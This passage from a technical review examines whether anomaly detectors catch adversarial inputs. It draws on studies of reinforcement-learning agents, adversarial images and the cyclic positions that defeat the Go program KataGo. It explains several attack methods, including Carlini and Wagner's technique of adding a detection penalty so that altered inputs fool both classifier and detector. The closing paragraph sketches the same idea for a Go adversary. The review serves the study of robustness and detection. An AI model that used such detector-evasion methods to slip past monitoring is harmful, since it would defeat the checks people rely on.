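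Shuffled readings also keep each sensor's usual range of values, but one detector detects them almost perfectly. It summarises how the readings change over a short period, and this summary includes the relations that the fault disturbs. The Mahalanobis distance had a mean AUROC of only 0.649 over all nine faults. Abnormal relations can therefore be easy to detect if the detector's summary captures them.

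One detector in the benchmark scored 0.901 when Mittag and colleagues compared time steps before and after the fault. But its scores also rise during normal flights, and it scored only 0.539, barely better than chance, when the comparison was with normal flights at the same moment. The same problem could arise in Go. Captures of large rings tend to come late in a game, so a novelty measure could appear to detect rings when it really detects a high move number.

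A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a timely alarm either. The detector with the best average AUROC, 0.874, predicts the next state and measures how wrong the prediction was. With the cautious threshold that Mittag and colleagues set, it took an average of 272 steps, out of a possible 334, to raise an alarm.

These scores show whether a detector recognises a change, but not whether the change makes the agent fail. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough comparison between detection and harm, because it defines the strength of the noise by how much it reduces the agent's reward. Its detector, also called DEEDEE, uses only two statistics for each sensor: the average reading over ten time steps, and how similar the latest reading is to the others in that period. The paper compares it with DEXTER, an earlier detector that uses 794 statistics. The table gives the AUROC for one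 type of noise added to the observations. In Cartpole an agent balances a pole on a cart, and in Reacher it moves a robot arm to a target.

| Loss of reward that defines the noise | Cartpole: DEEDEE | Cartpole: DEXTER | Reacher: DEEDEE | Reacher: DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

DEEDEE detects nearly harmless noise about as well as noise that halves the reward. DEXTER's scores correlate more closely with the damage, especially on Reacher. The comparison is imperfect because the agents in these tests had policies optimised for each noise level, so the noise may have reduced their reward less than the first column suggests.

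Aljaafari and colleagues argue that two statistics are enough because most anomalies change either the average level of a signal or its shape over a short period. That may well be true of faulty sensors and altered physics. But these are surface statistics, like stone counts and local patterns in Go, so their success on such tests gives little reason to expect them to work on rings.

*Beyond Penalization* (2026) tests a detector that measures how badly a generative model reconstructs an action, using agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. The detector's AUROC rises with the amount of noise added to the actions, reaching 1.0 at the largest amount. Large departures from normal data are easy to detect, but an adversary's actions need not depart that far.

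### New levels and uncertain decisions

A new level of a game is a more natural kind of novelty. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) trained agents on four levels of a platform game called CoinRun and then ran them on others. Their score is the agent's *policy entropy*, which is high when the agent spreads its probability evenly over many actions. Learning to play well did not make this score better at detecting new levels. Across eight agents that had mastered their own levels, the fully trained policy gave an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.76, while a copy saved after the first training update gave 0.71 to 0.78.

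Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish novelty of the input from uncertainty about the decision. Their agent chooses the picture quality for streamed video, and a simple rule takes over when an alarm goes off. One alarm responds to unfamiliar network conditions. Two others respond to disagreement, one among five agents about the best action and the other among five value functions about future reward. They argue that a policy may work well in unfamiliar conditions, where switching to the simple rule would make performance worse, and may be unreliable in familiar ones. They judge the alarms by the resulting video quality and report that the choice of alarm can make a dramatic difference.

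An agent can also fail without any change in its surroundings. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, trained a simulated car to brake for an obstacle on a road with a patch of varying friction. Random testing with starting conditions drawn from the training distribution needed an average of 30,298 attempts to find a failure, about twice the 15,000 used for training.

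They then fitted a Gaussian mixture to the starting conditions of failures that had occurred during training. Test cases drawn from this mixture produced a failure every six attempts on average. Gleave and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to normal activations, but here it describes the conditions in which the controller fails. These failures may still lie at the edges of the training distribution, for example at unusually high speeds, so they do not prove that common situations are dangerous.

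None of these detector tests includes states that an adversary reaches through legal moves. Nor do the earlier benchmarks that Aljaafari and colleagues describe, which alter gravity, wind, body mass, sensors or actions. One of them uses Pong, a game with an opponent, but corrupts the image instead of changing how the opponent plays. Gleave and colleagues' activation analysis still comes closest to such a test.

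### No direct measurement on rings

No published study appears to have run a standard novelty measure on cyclic Go positions. Wang and colleagues came closest by comparing KataGo's activations on boards with closed and open rings, but they did not fit a model of ordinary activations that could show whether either kind of board was unusual.

The robot analysis would need some adaptation for KataGo. A layer with 256 channels on a 19-by-19 board has 92,416 activations, compared with 128 for the robots, and the layer's full covariance matrix would have about 4.3 billion separate entries. Averaging each channel over the board reduces this to 32,896 but discards where on the board an activation occurs.

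The two channels that respond most strongly to rings also change sign depending on whose turn it is. A single Gaussian fitted to both players' turns would be centred between two groups of activations, so values found in neither group could be classed as typical. Avoiding this would require separate models for Black's and White's turns, or a mixture model that could separate them.

The ordinary positions used for comparison should match the ring positions in move number and size of lead, so that neither can explain a difference in activations. Games against programs that play oddly but lose, such as those that move at random or fill the board in a spiral, could serve the same purpose as the random blocker. If KataGo's activations were as unusual in those games as on boards with dangerous rings, a high unusualness score would again be a poor sign of defeat.

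## Image classifiers: are adversarial inputs unusual inputs?

The measurement that nobody has made on KataGo is routine for image classifiers. An *adversarial image* is one that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it but a person still sees the same thing. Researchers have argued for years about whether such images are unlike the classifier's training images, and have built many detectors on the assumption that they are.

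The attacker starts with a correctly classified image $x$ and looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the classifier get $x+\delta$ wrong. A quick method shifts each pixel value by the same small amount, up or down, whichever raises the classifier's loss. Stronger methods take many smaller steps, or search for the smallest change that works.

Tiny changes can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose part of a classifier multiplies the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image by weights of $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ and sums the results. Shifting each number by 0.01 in a random direction typically moves the sum by $0.01\times0.1\times\sqrt{3072}\approx0.06$. An attacker who chooses each direction to match the sign of the weight moves the sum by $0.01\times0.1\times3072\approx3.1$, about 55 times as far. This explains only part of the effect, because real classifiers are not simple sums, but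 it shows why random noise of the same size usually does little harm.

### Off the manifold

Another explanation is that adversarial images are a kind of out-of-distribution input. Almost no arrangement of pixels looks like a photograph, so natural images occupy a thin region of the space of possible images. Researchers call this region the *data manifold* and often picture it as a curved sheet. A classifier is trained on images from the sheet, but its boundaries between classes also extend into the empty space around it. In *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) argue that an image far from any boundary on the sheet may be close to a boundary just off the sheet.

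In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) took this view as their starting assumption and built a detector from two scores. One estimates how densely the training images of the predicted class $t$ surround the new image in the network's last hidden layer:

$$K(x)=\sum_{x_i\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\varphi(x)-\varphi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

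Here $X_t$ is the set of training images of class $t$, $\varphi$ gives the layer's activations, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the influence of a training image fades with distance. The other score measures uncertainty by how much the network's predictions vary over 50 runs, each with randomly chosen units switched off, much like disagreement within an ensemble.

The detector had to distinguish adversarial images from both clean images and images with equally large random noise. Its AUROC was 0.93 on handwritten digits (MNIST), 0.86 on small colour pictures of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and 0.90 on house numbers. The noisy images serve the same purpose as the randomly moving opponent in the robot experiments. The detector mostly told them apart from the attacks, which supports the off-manifold view.

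However, the detector learned how to combine the two scores from examples of the same attacks, so it did not rely on novelty alone. The scores could also conflict. One attack kept altering CIFAR-10 images well after the classifier first mislabelled them. The density score fell for 98.8% of these images, as expected, but the uncertainty score rose for only 4%, because pushing an image further into the wrong class usually made the network more certain.

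### Batches and single images

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) tested whether a batch of inputs could have come from the training distribution. For most of their attacks, 50 adversarial inputs were enough for the test to rule this out in all 200 repetitions, and for one attack ten were enough. But the test's statistical confidence falls as the batch shrinks, and it cannot identify a single adversarial input. It also failed to detect an attack that changed about one pixel of each digit, even with 500 images.

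A weak tendency can be obvious in a batch and invisible in one image. Suppose an attack raises some score by half a standard deviation on average. At a threshold that gives 5% false alarms, a single score reveals about 13% of attacks. The average of 50 scores has shifted by $0.5\sqrt{50}\approx3.5$ of its own standard deviations, so the same false alarm rate now catches 97% of batches. (These numbers are invented, and assume normal distributions.)

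A set of adversarial inputs can be unusual even when each input in it is ordinary. For example, a classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary images is wrong on 1%, and an attacker could collect only the images it gets wrong. Grosse and colleagues argue that adversarial inputs must come from a different distribution, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly, but this doesn't show that any individual input is unusual.

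The size of the difference is also a poor guide to how dangerous an input is. On one measure of distance from the original MNIST images, the strongest attack scored 0.60, while blurring them scored 1.02.

### Attackers who know about the detector

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers, including those of Feinman's and Grosse's teams. Six were much less effective than their designers had believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was present. All ten failed when the attacker knew about the detector.

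The attacker's method is to add a penalty for detection to the quantity that the attack minimises:

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert^2 + c\,\bigl(\ell(x')+\ell_{\text{det}}(x')\bigr).$$

The first term keeps the new image $x'$ close to the original. The term $\ell$ is small when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants, and $\ell_{\text{det}}$ is small when the detector accepts the image. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the terms. Some detectors forced the attacker to make larger changes, especially on MNIST. The best detector, Feinman's uncertainty score, required changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10, but people still could not see the changes.

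On CIFAR-10, the density score failed even when the attacker did not know about it. Carlini and Wagner found that 80% of adversarial images had a *higher* density score than the originals, meaning they were more familiar by this measure. Feinman and colleagues had found the opposite for 92% of images, using a different version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. That version changed as few pixels as possible, while the one Carlini and Wagner used kept the total squared change small. The networks also differed, but the conflict suggests that whether adversarial images look unusual depends partly on how the attacker makes them.

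Carlini and Wagner show that an image can fool the classifier without these detectors scoring it as unusual. This does not prove that adversarial images lie on the manifold. An image may contain an arrangement of pixels that no camera would produce and still get a normal score, because the detector relies on features that don't capture the difference.

Malinin and Gales trained networks to be uncertain about unfamiliar images, and reported that this made it hard to construct attacks that evade detection. Crecchi, Bacciu and Biggio (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, defended the off-manifold view by compressing a network's activations into a map of two or three dimensions. Natural and adversarial images formed separate clusters when the map was made from both kinds, but not when it was made from natural images alone. The activations therefore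 did differ, but finding the difference required examples of attacks. They had not yet tested their detector against attackers who knew about it.

### Two spheres

Nobody knows exactly where the manifold of photographs is, so Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, invented a problem in which the data distribution is known exactly. The data are points on two concentric spheres in $n$ dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Each example is drawn uniformly from one of the spheres, chosen with equal probability, and the classifier has to identify which sphere it came from.

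With $n=500$, the team trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, none of them repeated. The network made no mistakes on 10 million new points from each sphere, so its error rate on each sphere is below about 3 in 10 million, with 95% confidence.

Their attack moves a point in small steps that increase the network's loss, and after each step rescales it to its original length. The point therefore never leaves its sphere, and its correct label never changes. The attack still found errors. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error it found was 0.18 away on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. (The distance is less tiny when set against the gap of 0.3 between the spheres.)

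Every adversarial point in this problem lies exactly on the data distribution. The true density is uniform on each sphere, so even a perfect likelihood score would be the same for the adversarial point and its starting point. A Mahalanobis distance computed from the raw coordinates would also be the same for both, because here it depends only on a point's distance from the origin. One could call the errors rare by describing them as points in the network's error region, but that description comes from the errors themselves, as with the ever finer classes of ring.

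### How a network can be right for the wrong reasons

A simpler network shows how such errors arise. After a rotation of the coordinates, it puts a point $z$ on the outer sphere if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2 > 1 .$$

The network makes no errors at all if every coefficient $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2\approx0.59$ and 1. With unlimited training data, it learned coefficients in this range. When it was trained on a million examples, well over half of its 500 coefficients fell outside the range, yet it made no errors on 20 million test points.

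A typical point on the inner sphere spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so each $z_i^2$ is about $1/500$ and the sum is close to the average of the coefficients. That average can be right even when most of the coefficients are wrong. But if one coefficient is 1.2, the point with all its length along that axis gives a sum of 1.2, and the network puts it on the wrong sphere. The errors occur around such directions, which random sampling practically never reaches. Wu's account of rings in Go is similar, since the running total of liberties he describes is right for almost every group the network processes.

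Training does not reliably remove these errors. Gilmer and colleagues started one network with all its coefficients correct and continued training it. Its average loss fell, but within 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again.

### Rare errors that are close to everything

Let $\mu$ be the fraction of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, and $d$ the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error. Gilmer and colleagues prove that for any classifier with an accuracy of at least 50% but below 100%, $d$ is at most of the order of

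$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction $p$ of a normal distribution lies. The expression itself is a close estimate of the greatest possible distance.

For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\approx2.33$ and $\sqrt{500}\approx22.4$, so the average distance can be no more than about 0.10. On a sphere in three dimensions, the average distance to errors covering 1% of the surface could be about 1.2.

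The proof uses the known geometric result that, of all regions covering a given share of a sphere, a single round cap, like the ice around a pole, is farthest on average from the rest of the sphere. Splitting the errors into scattered patches brings them closer to other points. In high dimensions, even a small cap reaches almost to the equator. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so its height towards any pole is typically only about $1/\sqrt{500}\approx0.045$. Nearly all the points therefore lie close to the equator, and a cap has to come down to a height of 0.10 to contain even 1% of them.

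This is how an error can be rare and still close to almost every point. Doubling the distance to the nearest error from 0.10 to 0.21 requires reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1.6 in a million.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and the measured distances were all near the theoretical maximum. The networks' errors were therefore not unusually badly placed. In this problem, the errors can only be much farther away if there are fewer of them.

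A classifier can avoid all errors on the spheres by comparing a point's distance from the origin with 1.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a general method of constructing features that, according to the paper, gives a nearly perfect classifier for the spheres even under attack.

### Do real images behave like the spheres?

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the argument to any number of classes spread over a high-dimensional sphere. Unless a region is very small, almost every point on the sphere is a short step away from it, whatever the region's shape. But *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that this depends on how widely the data are spread. In a 100-dimensional example, the best available classifier becomes quite robust when both classes occupy small regions instead of covering most of the sphere.

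Handwritten digits are also less evenly spread than the spheres, since they vary mostly in about 100 of their 784 dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of MNIST and was 6.59 away from a typical image. A standard network they trained had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away. The geometry of the digits therefore doesn't force errors to be so close. Another team's network, trained on adversarial images, had an error rate of 1.4%, but its errors were about 5.0 away.

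The spheres therefore prove that adversarial inputs *can* lie entirely within the data distribution. They do not show that adversarial photographs do.

### Errors on and off the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) checked this directly in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They took the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and created images by shifting, shearing, resizing and rotating the letters within fixed limits. The manifold is known because it contains exactly the images this process can produce.

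Ordinary attacks, which may change any pixel, moved images off the manifold in an almost perpendicular direction, and the nearest point on the manifold was nearly always the original image. On a dataset of handwritten characters, many attacks also changed background pixels that never vary in the data, so the altered images have zero probability.

The team then restricted the attacker to changes that the image-making process allows, such as a different rotation. Successful attacks still existed but were significantly harder to find. For real datasets, the team had to approximate the manifold with a generative model, and the changes often looked meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8.

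As the number of training images rose from 250 to 40,000, the classifier made fewer mistakes on new images and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial images are ordinary generalization errors that an attacker finds by searching rather than by chance. The relationship between mistakes on new images and the success of on-manifold attacks was weaker for pictures of clothing, where their model of the manifold was less accurate.

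This largely reconciles the two sides. Feinman's team was right that ordinary attacks usually leave the data manifold, since an attacker who may change any pixel has many more directions that lead off the manifold than along it. But an attack can also succeed without leaving it, as Gilmer's team argued. An image on the manifold can still be uncommon, for example if it combines a rare font with an extreme rotation, because being on the manifold means only that the data source could produce it.

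### What the detectors measure

The criticism by Li and colleagues applies even to detectors tested only on unaltered images from other sources. Feature scores measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and uncertainty scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which of its known labels to assign. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

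To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, they trained a separate classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, though no practical detector has the unfamiliar images to train on. On a difficult dataset, the classifier's error stayed above 5% even with the largest network they tried. Common uncertainty scores did much worse. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, these scores accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones, averaged over 14 networks and several datasets.

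More training data can make uncertainty less useful for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, because an ensemble's members converge on the same answers even for those inputs. In a test with images of airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training set grew.

An exact density model does not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions with means 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. A model that fits the familiar data perfectly scores an input by its distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left ranks inputs by how far to the right they lie, and reaches 0.92. The perfect model does worse because it also flags inputs near $-2$, where unfamiliar data almost never occur.

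Adding an "anything else" label to the classifier helps only with inputs that resemble the examples given for that label. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else". The network then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did not reject hamsters and mice.

A detector could perfectly identify images from a different distribution and still be a poor guide to mistakes. The noisy images in Feinman's experiments came from a different distribution, but the CIFAR-10 classifier still labelled 79% of them correctly, compared with 83% of clean images. Li and colleagues note that people often want a classifier to handle changes like this instead of flagging them. Explicitly training a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar images lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones by over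 10%.

### How far the comparison with Go goes

An exploited Go position is most like an on-manifold adversarial image. Legal play produces only legal boards, so a Go adversary cannot do the equivalent of altering a background pixel that never varies. It can still produce boards that are very improbable in self-play, so the question for Go is how common a position is, not whether it is possible.

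Stutz and colleagues reduced errors for on-manifold images by adding more data of the same kind, but this approach has worked less well in Go. KataGo's weakness to double cuts lasted through almost a year of ordinary training and disappeared only after Wu added examples. Stutz's letters came evenly from the whole range of fonts and rotations, so more data filled the gaps, whereas more self-play mostly adds the kinds of position it already produces.

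Distance also means different things in the two settings. An image attacker can jump directly to any nearby image, so the distance to the nearest error matters a great deal. The smallest change to a Go board is a whole stone, which can decide the game. People usually assume that a faint change to a photograph leaves its label the same, but an expert had to check that the two boards in each one-stone pair were equivalent.

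A Go adversary also has to reach the error through play, with the victim choosing every other move. An error close to the current board can therefore be impossible to reach, while one dozens of moves away can be almost certain to occur because the victim's own moves help bring it about. The theorem about spheres covers neither case, because it assumes points spread evenly over a continuous surface and measures distance without accounting for whether an opponent can get from one point to another.

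Carlini and Wagner's method could carry over to Go more directly, by training an adversary with a penalty for positions that a novelty detector flags. However, the adversary would have to avoid detection through a whole game with only a few hundred possible moves each turn, while an image attacker can adjust thousands of pixel values at once. No published Go attack appears to have used this approach, so it is unknown how much such a detector would hinder an adversary trained to evade it.
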